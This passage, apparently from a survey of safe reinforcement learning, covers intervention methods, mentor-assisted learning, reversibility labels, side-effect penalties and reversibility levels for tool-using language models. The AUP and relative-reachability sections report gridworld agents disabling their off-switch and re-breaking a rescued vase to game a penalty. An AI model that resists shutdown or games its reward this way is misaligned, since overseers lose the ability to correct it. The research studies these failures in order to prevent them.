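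In a deterministic world where every dead end leads to a violation within H steps, a threshold of γ^H blocks exactly the actions that lead to dead ends. Those actions score at least γ^H, while actions that keep the agent out of dead ends score 0. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the threshold is about 0.35.

When outcomes are random, DEA-RRL limits repeated risks no better than the caps based on dead-end values. At a threshold of 0.25, it would let the robot push and pull until the mug fell. The forward policy's score of 1 is too high to be a useful limit, but it correctly predicts what happens if the robot carries on.

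In simulated navigation among hazards, DEA-RRL usually gained much more reward than Recovery RL. On PointGoal1, a task with a very simple simulated robot, DEA-RRL earned an average reward of 14.1, compared with 1.2 for Recovery RL, and had 236 violations during training, compared with 408. With a four-legged robot, the two methods earned the same reward, but DEA-RRL had more violations (706, compared with 546). These counts exclude accidents in the two million steps recorded for pre-training. Half of those steps came from an agent learning without constraints and half from random actions.

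### Comparing an action with the backup

A fixed risk threshold causes trouble in states that are already dangerous. If the mug is wobbling and even the best response loses it 30 percent of the time, a threshold of 0.25 rejects everything. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, instead ask how much risk an action adds compared with what a backup policy μ would do:

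$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu)$$

In SAILR, the backup policy takes over if the estimated risk Q̄ of the proposed action exceeds that of the backup policy's action by more than a threshold η. The real robot then continues under the backup policy, but the forward policy's training data record the episode as ending at the takeover with a reward of −1. Daneshmand and colleagues list SAILR among the methods that leave the credit problem uncorrected. But if the forward policy's data stop at the takeover, that policy can't be credited with the backup policy's rescue.

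| Method | What triggers a takeover or refusal | What acts next | What the forward policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC, SQRL | The proposed action's score | Another draw from the forward policy | The action that passed |
| Leave No Trace | A low chance of getting back | The backward policy | Only its own executed actions |
| Recovery RL | Risk under the agent's current behaviour | The recovery policy | The proposed action with the recovery policy's result |
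| DEA-RRL | Risk under the best recovery policy | The recovery policy | The same as in Recovery RL |
| SafeExplorer | Distance from the upright pose | The recovery controller, until the robot is back in the safe region | Its own actions, plus imitation of successful rescues |
| SAILR | Added risk compared with the backup policy | The backup policy | An episode that ends with −1 |

SAILR also bounds the risk of a violation after training, when the intervention rule is switched off. Let ε now be the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return in the modified task, where takeovers end the episode. The learned policy's probability of a violation, discounted over time, is then at most ε higher than the backup policy's. This bound requires a suitable intervention rule and known unsafe states that the agent can never leave and that give no reward. The backup policy needs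 to be safe only from the starting state.

The price is lost reward. Compared with any other policy π*, the learned policy loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

where P_G(π*) is the probability that the rule would ever overrule π*. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the rule would overrule the best policy in 1 percent of runs, the loss is at most 2 plus ε. But if the best policy begins by pushing the mug and the rule forbids pushing, P_G is 1 and the bound is 200, twice the highest possible return. The safety guarantee still holds, but nothing then guarantees that the robot will be any good at its task.

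## How little outside help is enough?

SAILR's safety guarantee depends on a backup policy, which somebody has to supply. An agent always needs some outside information of this kind, however capable it is.

### Two identical doors

As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner can only guess between two identical doors, one of which opens onto a pit it can't climb out of. If a coin toss decides where the pit goes, the learner falls in half the time. Its chance of surviving ten such pairs of doors is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner has no information about where the pit is until it opens a door.

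The amount of help an agent needs depends on how far it can apply each answer to cases it hasn't asked about. For example, someone who knows where the pits are can keep the agent out of them with ten answers, but one answer is enough if the agent also knows that the pits are all on the same side.

### When a few questions are not enough

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. On each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and chooses an action, which has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities. It can carry answers over because of an assumption called local generalization:

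$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here πᵐ(x) is what the mentor would do in x. If the agent instead does in x what the mentor did in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that asks a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause catastrophe in some environments, even though the mentor would certainly avoid it.

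The construction divides the inputs, which are random points between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its ends. Because neither action is risky at the boundaries, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore can't be used to work out which action is safe in the others.

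Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's policy in this example amounts to 10,000 arbitrary choices. Learning becomes possible if the policy comes from a simpler class, as measured by its VC dimension. With two actions, this is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of actions. Rules of the form "pull the mug back if it is less than x cm from the edge" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule pulls the mug back from the farther of two positions but not from the nearer one.

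Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can do almost as well as the mentor if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily on particular points. As T grows, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, the proof requires a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension.

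### Doing the job as well as surviving

An agent with no other task can easily avoid catastrophe. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They define regret as the difference between the mentor's and the agent's expected reward over T steps when both start in the same state. An agent that falls into a pit at the start therefore has a regret of almost T.

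The agent keeps a set of candidate policies, each with a weight, and works as follows:

1. It draws a proposed action according to the weights.
2. It looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. If the distance is greater than ε, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and remembers the answer.
3. Otherwise it carries out its own proposal.
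4. On a random share k/T of all steps, it also asks in order to check itself, and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with the mentor.

With n-dimensional states, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). A simplified version of the proof uses n = 1 and T = 1,000,000 steps, and ignores constants and logarithms. The random checks limit the number of disagreements with the mentor to about T/k, or 32. Because of the distance test, each disagreement adds at most ε, or 0.001, to the risk of ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone. The total added risk is therefore at most about 0.032.

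To get from this risk to reward, the proof considers what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent actually visits. This splits the regret into a loss from being in worse states and a loss from taking worse actions in them. Straying from the mentor's path costs at most T, so a risk of 0.032 costs at most about 32,000 of a possible million. In general, regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about

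$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Both shrink to zero as a share of T, but very slowly when states have many dimensions. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so a robot that treated each image as its state would have to ask for help almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

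The theorem also requires the agent to observe the state fully, to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and to measure distances between states perfectly. Perfect distances amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The distances must also reflect danger. If a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray is much riskier than a 3 mm one, the two must count as far apart. For the mug robot, a position just inside the edge of the table must count as far from one just beyond it. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent needs only the distances, not the encoding behind them. But whoever designs a suitable distance measure already provides some information about where the dangers are.

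The mentor only has to act, without labelling anything as safe or unsafe. He doesn't need to recognise every catastrophe, as long as he avoids them. The agent learns to do about as well as the mentor does, so if he sometimes breaks mugs, the guarantee allows the agent to break them about as often.

### Outdoing a cautious adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a method that can do better than the human adviser it asks for help. It assumes a finite number of states, actions and possible worlds. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have at least a small fixed probability of taking one of the best actions. An adviser who picks at random meets both conditions if every available action is harmless.

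Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a possible world and how the adviser would behave in it. The agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. But it takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't yet discarded. Otherwise it delegates the decision and watches what the adviser does. With the two doors, the adviser never goes left under one hypothesis and never goes right under another, so the agent delegates. When it sees the adviser go right, it discards the wrong hypothesis and never has to ask about these doors again.

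The guarantee depends on the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many future steps affect its decisions. If the horizon grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on the number of delegations grows tenfold and the bound on lost reward grows a thousandfold, so the bound on the share of reward lost falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

The number of hypotheses N is a bigger obstacle, because both bounds grow at least as fast as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, the regret bound doesn't rule out the agent losing everything unless its horizon exceeds 10¹² steps, even if every other factor in the bound is 1. The agent may do much better in practice than the proof guarantees, but Kosoy reports no experiments.

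### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to a finite number of worlds. Its agent can consider a class as large as all the worlds that a computer program can simulate. The agent selects worlds in order, starting with the most probable, until the total probability it assigns to them exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across the selected worlds.

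Suppose the mug robot considers three worlds, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pushing the mug is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, while leaving it alone is worth 0.5 in all of them. With β = 0.8, the robot ignores the third world and pushes. With β = 0.95, it has to include the third world, so it leaves the mug alone.

Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. The more the mentor seems likely to gain compared with the agent's own worst case, the more often the agent defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero, but they give no rate for either.

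Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. It uses the same uncertainty that defeats the learner at the two doors. For any event E, such as a mug breaking, imagine a twin of the real world that is identical until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish the twin from the real world. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the twin in mind, and causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or lets the mentor decide. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

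$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the probability the agent initially assigns to the real world, and c_E is the twin's initial probability divided by w(μ). If w(μ) is 0.001 and c_E is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise w(μ) considerably.

Nobody has to describe E in advance or be able to recognise it. But the theorem applies equally to good events, so a robot pessimistic enough never to be the first to break a mug may also never be the first to repair one. The agent also takes too much computation to run unless it considers only very simple worlds.

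In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplify the design and prove a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan is −1 or less. If L = 99 and the plan otherwise earns a constant reward of 1, the agent hands over control once the plan's chance of leading to −99 forever reaches 2 percent.

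Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn what they know. A takeover starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent is clearly worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). The mentors' share of the steps goes to zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, takeovers around step one million last about 230 steps, and the agent acts alone for an average of only 99 steps between them, so the mentors are in control about 70 percent of the time. Around step one billion, their share is about 26 percent.

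### Declining to act

Sometimes no mentor is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with two pieces of prior knowledge. The agent knows that it can always abstain for a reward of exactly 0, and it knows one situation in which acting earns more than abstaining. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

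If acting earns a reward of 0.5 in the known situation and L is 0.1, then acting is certain to earn a positive reward in any situation less than 5 away. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts somewhat beyond that distance, because it has to learn where else acting is beneficial. It acts within a trusted region unless the evidence shows that acting there does harm. The region is larger when the agent has more steps ahead, since it can then tolerate larger mistakes. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero.

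They also prove that this caution is necessary. An agent that always acts on its first step, whatever the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. But caution doesn't help if every situation is far from the known one. The agent can't safely find out whether acting is good or disastrous, and it learns nothing by abstaining, so it may have to pass up rewards forever. The method also needs a harmless way to abstain, such as the robot leaving the mug alone. A car on a motorway can't safely do nothing.

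### Asking whether there is a way back

Xie and colleagues developed a more practical method called PAINT (proactive agent interventions). A person helps in two ways, by resetting the scene and by saying whether the agent could still have returned to its starting region from certain recorded states.

PAINT uses the answers to change the Q-values. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, the new target for Q(s, a) is

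$$\hat R(s')\big(r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big) + \big(1-\hat R(s')\big)\,\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

R̂(s′) is 1 if a person has labelled s′ reversible and 0 if they have labelled it irreversible. If s′ has no label, R̂(s′) is a neural network's estimate between 0 and 1. R_min is the lowest reward in the task, and ε is a small extra penalty (not the distance in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm). The fraction is the value of receiving slightly less than the lowest reward forever. With γ = 0.99, R_min = 0 and ε = 0.1, it is −10.

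Suppose a pull earns no reward now, the next state is worth 50, and the network gives that state a 0.95 chance of being reversible. The target is 0.95 × 0.99 × 50 + 0.05 × (−10), or about 46.5. If that chance were 1, the target would be 49.5.

In a deterministic world, any positive ε makes every action that leads to an irreversible state worth less than every action that leads to a reversible one, whatever policy the agent follows. The proof for random outcomes is much more restrictive. With γ = 0.99, it covers only bad actions with less than a 1 percent chance of leading to a reversible state. The mug robot's push doesn't qualify as a bad action, because the mug stays on the table 80 percent of the time.

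The same network determines when the agent asks for help. The agent requests a reset if the network's estimate for the current state falls below 0.5, so nobody has to watch it the rest of the time. Xie and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that 0.5 worked well on all the tasks they tested, while high values such as 0.9 sometimes did worse.

Before the reset, the agent makes random moves (300 in the two object-handling tasks) to give the network more varied examples of irreversible states. In a maze, the agent learned less efficiently without these moves. On a real robot, however, a false alarm would trigger 300 random moves among objects still intact.

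### Seventeen questions for 100,000 steps

PAINT, by Xie and colleagues, uses binary search to avoid asking for most labels. Suppose the agent has taken 100,000 steps since the last reset. A person first judges whether the agent could still have got back from its state at step 50,000. If it could, every earlier state was reversible too, and the person next judges step 75,000. If the agent could not have got back from there, every later state was irreversible too, and the person next judges step 62,500. Each answer halves the number of steps left to search. About 17 answers are enough to find the first irreversible state, because 2¹⁷ (131,072) is more than 100,000, and that state determines the label of every other one.

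The method assumes that an irreversible state is never followed by a reversible one. This is true by definition if the person judges whether the agent can get back without help, because an agent that can return from a later state can also return from any state on the way there.

But the assumption fails if somebody picks up the mug during a recording, or if the person judges safety instead of reversibility. Suppose the owner forbids mugs at the edge of the table, and the robot leaves one there from step 10,000 to step 12,000 before pulling it back. The mug is in an acceptable place at step 50,000, so the search labels the whole first half acceptable and never finds the violation.

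Wrong answers also do more damage than in ordinary labelling, because a single error on the first question mislabels up to 50,000 states. If each answer has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 17 are right is 84 percent. Xie and colleagues tested a more robust version that also asks about neighbouring states and takes the majority answer. They made 20 percent of the answers wrong, either in the maze's trenches or just outside them. With ten states per question, the agent succeeded 60 percent of the time when the errors labelled irreversible states as reversible, and 80 percent of the time when they labelled reversible states as irreversible. This version would need about 170 answers for 100,000 steps.

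### What the labels bought

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks and compared it with SQRL and SMBPO, which need a safety label at every step. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Task | What counts as irreversible | Labels with PAINT | With a label at every step | Resets with PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Entering a trench | 3,260 | 200,000 | One every 500 steps, on a fixed schedule |
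| Placing a mug | Dropping it outside a boundary | 1,021 | – | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | – | 124 |
| Running (half-cheetah) | Flipping over | 8,748 | 3 million | About 750 |

PAINT used about 1/61 as many labels in the maze and 1/343 as many for the running task. At Saunders and colleagues' 0.8 seconds per label, labeling would take a person 43 minutes instead of 44 hours for the maze, and about two hours instead of 667 for the running task. Judging whether a robot could still get back may take longer than 0.8 seconds per state, but the time saved would still be large.

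The agent can reduce the number of questions further by asking only about states where the network is unsure. In the maze, it then needed fewer than 100 labels and succeeded about as often. But with this method, nobody corrects the mistakes the network is confident about.

The label counts leave out some of the help. In the mug task, the agent started with 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of irreversible states. Its 80 resets, at about 13 questions each, account for the 1,021 labels in the table, so the table apparently excludes the 1,000 examples. Including them would roughly double the total.

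PAINT's strongest result is on the running task, where it needed about as many resets as a version of SMBPO that received a label at every step and called for help as soon as the runner flipped over. PAINT used 0.3 percent of the labels.

PAINT's comparison with Leave No Trace and reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) is harder to interpret. In the two object-handling tasks, PAINT needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods. But neither Leave No Trace nor RAE uses reversibility labels, and Xie and colleagues tested both in unfavourable versions. Leave No Trace had a 0/1 reset reward, the version that needed more hard resets in most of Kim and colleagues' tests. It also requested a reset after one failed return, although Eysenbach and colleagues had cut resets by more than half by waiting for four failed returns. RAE had no rule for requesting help, so Xie and colleagues had to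 add one. The results show that a few thousand labels can save many resets, but it's unclear how much of the gap would remain if the other methods were better tuned.

PAINT still has to learn from accidents. If the agent first reaches an irreversible state late in training, the network may classify it as reversible, and the agent may then stay stuck for a long time without asking for help. PAINT also assumes that the best policy visits only states the agent can return from. It would therefore penalise the robot for putting the mug in the dishwasher rack.

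### How accurate must the network be?

Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much an inaccurate network can cost. Let δ be its largest error in any state. Compared with the best policy, the one that the agent learns then loses at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

in value, whatever the state and action. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is negligible, so that no value can exceed 100. An error of 0.05 can then shift the target by up to 0.05 × 100 = 5 at each step. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, this adds up to 500. The proof counts it twice, because the agent may undervalue the best policy and overvalue its own. The bound therefore allows a loss of 1,000 where the most an agent could lose is 100.

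The bound is informative only when δ is below 0.005, and it guarantees a loss of no more than 10 only when δ is at most 0.0005. Because δ is the largest error in any state, one badly misjudged state makes the bound useless. In the maze, the network classified every region off the route to the goal as irreversible, including many that were reversible, so δ was probably close to 1. With the same discount and rewards, the bound would then allow a loss of about 20,000. Xie and colleagues consider these errors helpful because they kept the agent from exploring areas it didn't need.

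## When does "can be undone" fail to mean "safe"?

Even if PAINT's network classified every state correctly, it would only determine whether the robot can return to the start. PAINT would therefore still allow any harm that leaves the robot able to return.

### Harm before the return

On a rainy day, a household robot locks the front door while its owner is in the garden, and unlocks it an hour later. The door ends up as it was, but the owner has spent an hour in the rain.

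A return path can't rule out this kind of harm. Pflueger and Everett's argument that such a path proves an action safe assumes that the unsafe states U form a positive invariant set:

$$s \in U \;\text{ and }\; P(s'\mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s' \in U$$

If the robot can get from "unlocked" to "locked" and back, any positive invariant set that contains one of these states also contains the other. So no choice of U that satisfies the assumption can make "locked" unsafe and "unlocked" safe. If a designer considers only "locked" unsafe, the assumption fails, but the search still finds a way back and approves the action. The check ignores earlier lockouts, so it also approves every repetition, even though n lockouts that each do harm h do total harm nh.

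One repair is to give the state a memory. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let z record whether the robot has ever been in an unsafe state:

$$z_{t+1} = \max\big(z_t,\; I(s_{t+1})\big)$$

By construction, once z becomes 1, it stays 1. Locking the door takes the robot from (unlocked, 0) to (locked, 1), and unlocking it leads to (unlocked, 1). No action leads back to (unlocked, 0), so the search for a way back fails and the robot does not lock the door. But I(s) is a safety label for every state, and the return check was meant to replace such labels. Storing the robot's whole history instead would need no labels, but then no state would ever recur and every action would look irreversible, as in Rahaman and colleagues' test with a clock.

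### One-way actions worth taking

The opposite error is to refuse a harmless action because it can't be undone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that breaks a vase on its shortest route with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo the damage, but the first could have walked around the vase, while the second has to break eggs to do its job.

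A rule that forbids irreversible actions would stop an agent from making an omelette, however much anyone wants it, because breaking eggs is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for each irreversible action. If the penalty is 10, the omelette is worth 50 and a shortcut that breaks a vase is worth 1, the agent makes the omelette and goes around the vase. It would break the vase if the shortcut were worth 11, so the penalty has to reflect how much the vase matters.

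### Whose undo, and at what price?

Reversibility also depends on who undoes the action. The robot can't reach a mug on the floor, but the mug's owner can easily pick it up. By contrast, a software agent that gives up its own access rights may need an administrator to restore them, and the administrator may not be available.

Undoing an action can also be expensive. A booking agent that cancels a flight may be able to book the same seat again for 400 euros more. The cancellation still has a degree of reversibility of 1, because that measure doesn't include the cost of undoing it. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own measure, which accounts for how long a return takes but not for any reward lost on the way.

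Information is even harder to take back. An agent can delete a message from a server, but the people who read it still know what it said. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A log of past changes may meet only the first condition.

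### How much did the agent lose?

A yes-or-no test also treats one broken vase like a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative starts from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount. Without discounting (γ_r = 1), R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. The simplest penalty, called unreachability, is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is a baseline state for comparison. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all states:

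$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

The baseline here is the mug at the centre, without discounting. From there, the robot can get the mug to the centre with probability 1, the edge with probability 0.8 and the floor with probability 1, since it can push and pull until the mug falls. With the mug on the floor, the first two probabilities drop to 0, so the penalty is (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6. With the mug at the edge, only the probability of reaching the centre falls, from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03.

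Krakovna and colleagues show the benefit of relative reachability in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box even if it later pushes the box back. Unreachability therefore gives both pushes the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter route. Relative reachability penalises the push into the corner more, because that push cuts off every state in which the box is elsewhere.

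Relative reachability can penalize breaking a hundred vases only about twice as much as breaking one. Suppose a state records only which of n vases are whole. After breaking k of them, the agent can reach only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all states, so the total penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has little reason to avoid breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but that would again require people to judge states.

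### Compared with what?

The penalty also needs a baseline, and the obvious choice, the agent's starting state, can make the agent interfere needlessly. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a sushi restaurant environment, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is intact. Relative reachability measured against the starting state penalizes the agent for that loss, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, even though it can reach its goal just as fast without interfering.

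An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline causes another problem, called offsetting. In another test, a vase on a belt will break unless the agent takes it off, and the agent gets a reward for doing so. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty while the vase is whole. The policy that scores highest is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

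The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent may be penalized once for rescuing the vase, but from the next step on the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination with 20 random seeds. The table shows whether the agent behaved as intended. The relative reachability rows use the version described above, which counts losses of access but not gains.

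| Penalty | Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase whole | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | yes | yes | no |
| Unreachability | Inaction | yes | only without discounting | no |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | yes | only without discounting | yes |
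| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

Unreachability with the starting state passed the sushi test only because its penalty had no influence. The agent could not get back to the start whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1. An agent without a penalty also left the sushi alone most of the time and nearly always kept the vase whole, so those two tests mainly show which penalties make a harmless agent worse. Only the box test required a penalty to improve behaviour.

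The tests also used more outside information than appears in the formulas. The agent had a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing. For each penalty and gridworld, the researchers tried eight penalty sizes and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. Choosing the penalty size this way relied on someone having already decided that the box should stay out of the corner.

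### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. They start from the possibility that the designer got the reward wrong and will correct it later. A correction is worthless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected goal requires. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, learns a Q-function for each and penalises any action that changes their values:

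$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 if the robot waits, and 7, 6 and 5 if it pushes the mug. The sizes of the changes add up to 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, and the values for waiting add up to 20. With λ = 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the penalty for pushing the mug is 0.67 × 4/20 = 0.134.

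The gain of 1 counts against the push as much as a loss of 1 would. If only losses were penalized, an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty. An agent that does nothing gets switched off and loses its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, while one that disables the switch keeps that ability, so disabling the switch is a large gain compared with doing nothing.

Designers don't have to choose the auxiliary goals carefully. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in the gridworlds where they varied the number. They take this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to change together, so protecting arbitrary goals also protects the one the designer should have specified. This is plausible for a crate stuck in a corner, which interferes with many goals, but small gridworlds provide little evidence of how far it holds elsewhere.

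Seven agents were compared in five gridworlds. Each agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
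| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Model-free AUP failed the off-switch test because it compared the two options over a single step, and the shutdown came two steps later. Turner and colleagues calculate that this one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing continued operation with shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with γ = 0.996. The planning version used a perfect model to follow both options for nine steps, long enough to include the shutdown.

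Most of AUP's advantage over relative reachability comes from the baseline and from counting gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it makes the same two choices. Krakovna and colleagues also found that, with the inaction baseline, penalising only losses let the agent disable its off-switch. But they warn that penalising gains can prevent more of the changes people want an agent to make.

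The weight λ needs tuning too. If it exceeds 1, the agent never finishes a task that ends the episode, because finishing makes every auxiliary goal unreachable and leaves a negative reward of 1 − λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This assumes that somebody can recognise those outcomes.

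### What the stepwise baseline costs

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting in these tests, but on its own it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline already includes the broken vase. To penalize the agent for the break, the method must simulate what happens if the agent stops right after putting the vase on the belt, and compare that with what happens if it stops one step earlier.

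Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but somebody would have to define one like this for each task.

Some offsetting is also good behaviour. A robot that opens the fridge to fetch milk should close it afterwards. The stepwise baseline penalises the robot for opening the door, and closing it doesn't remove that penalty. AUP adds a further penalty for closing the door, because saving the food changes which goals are attainable compared with leaving the door open. An inaction baseline would encourage the robot to close the fridge, for the same reason that it encourages the robot to break the vase. Telling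 these cases apart requires knowing that people want the vase whole and the fridge shut.

Neither measure would stop the robot from locking its owner out in the rain. Locking the door hardly changes which states the robot can reach or which goals it can pursue, because unlocking it takes one step. Both formulas measure only the robot's options, so they leave out the hour the owner lost.

### Five levels of undo for software tools

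These problems are now practical ones for language models that act through software tools, which are functions for reading files, changing databases, sending messages and so on. Waghmare and Sufi propose five levels of reversibility for calls to such tools:

| Level | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
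| R2 | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nothing can recall or make good | Never act without approval |

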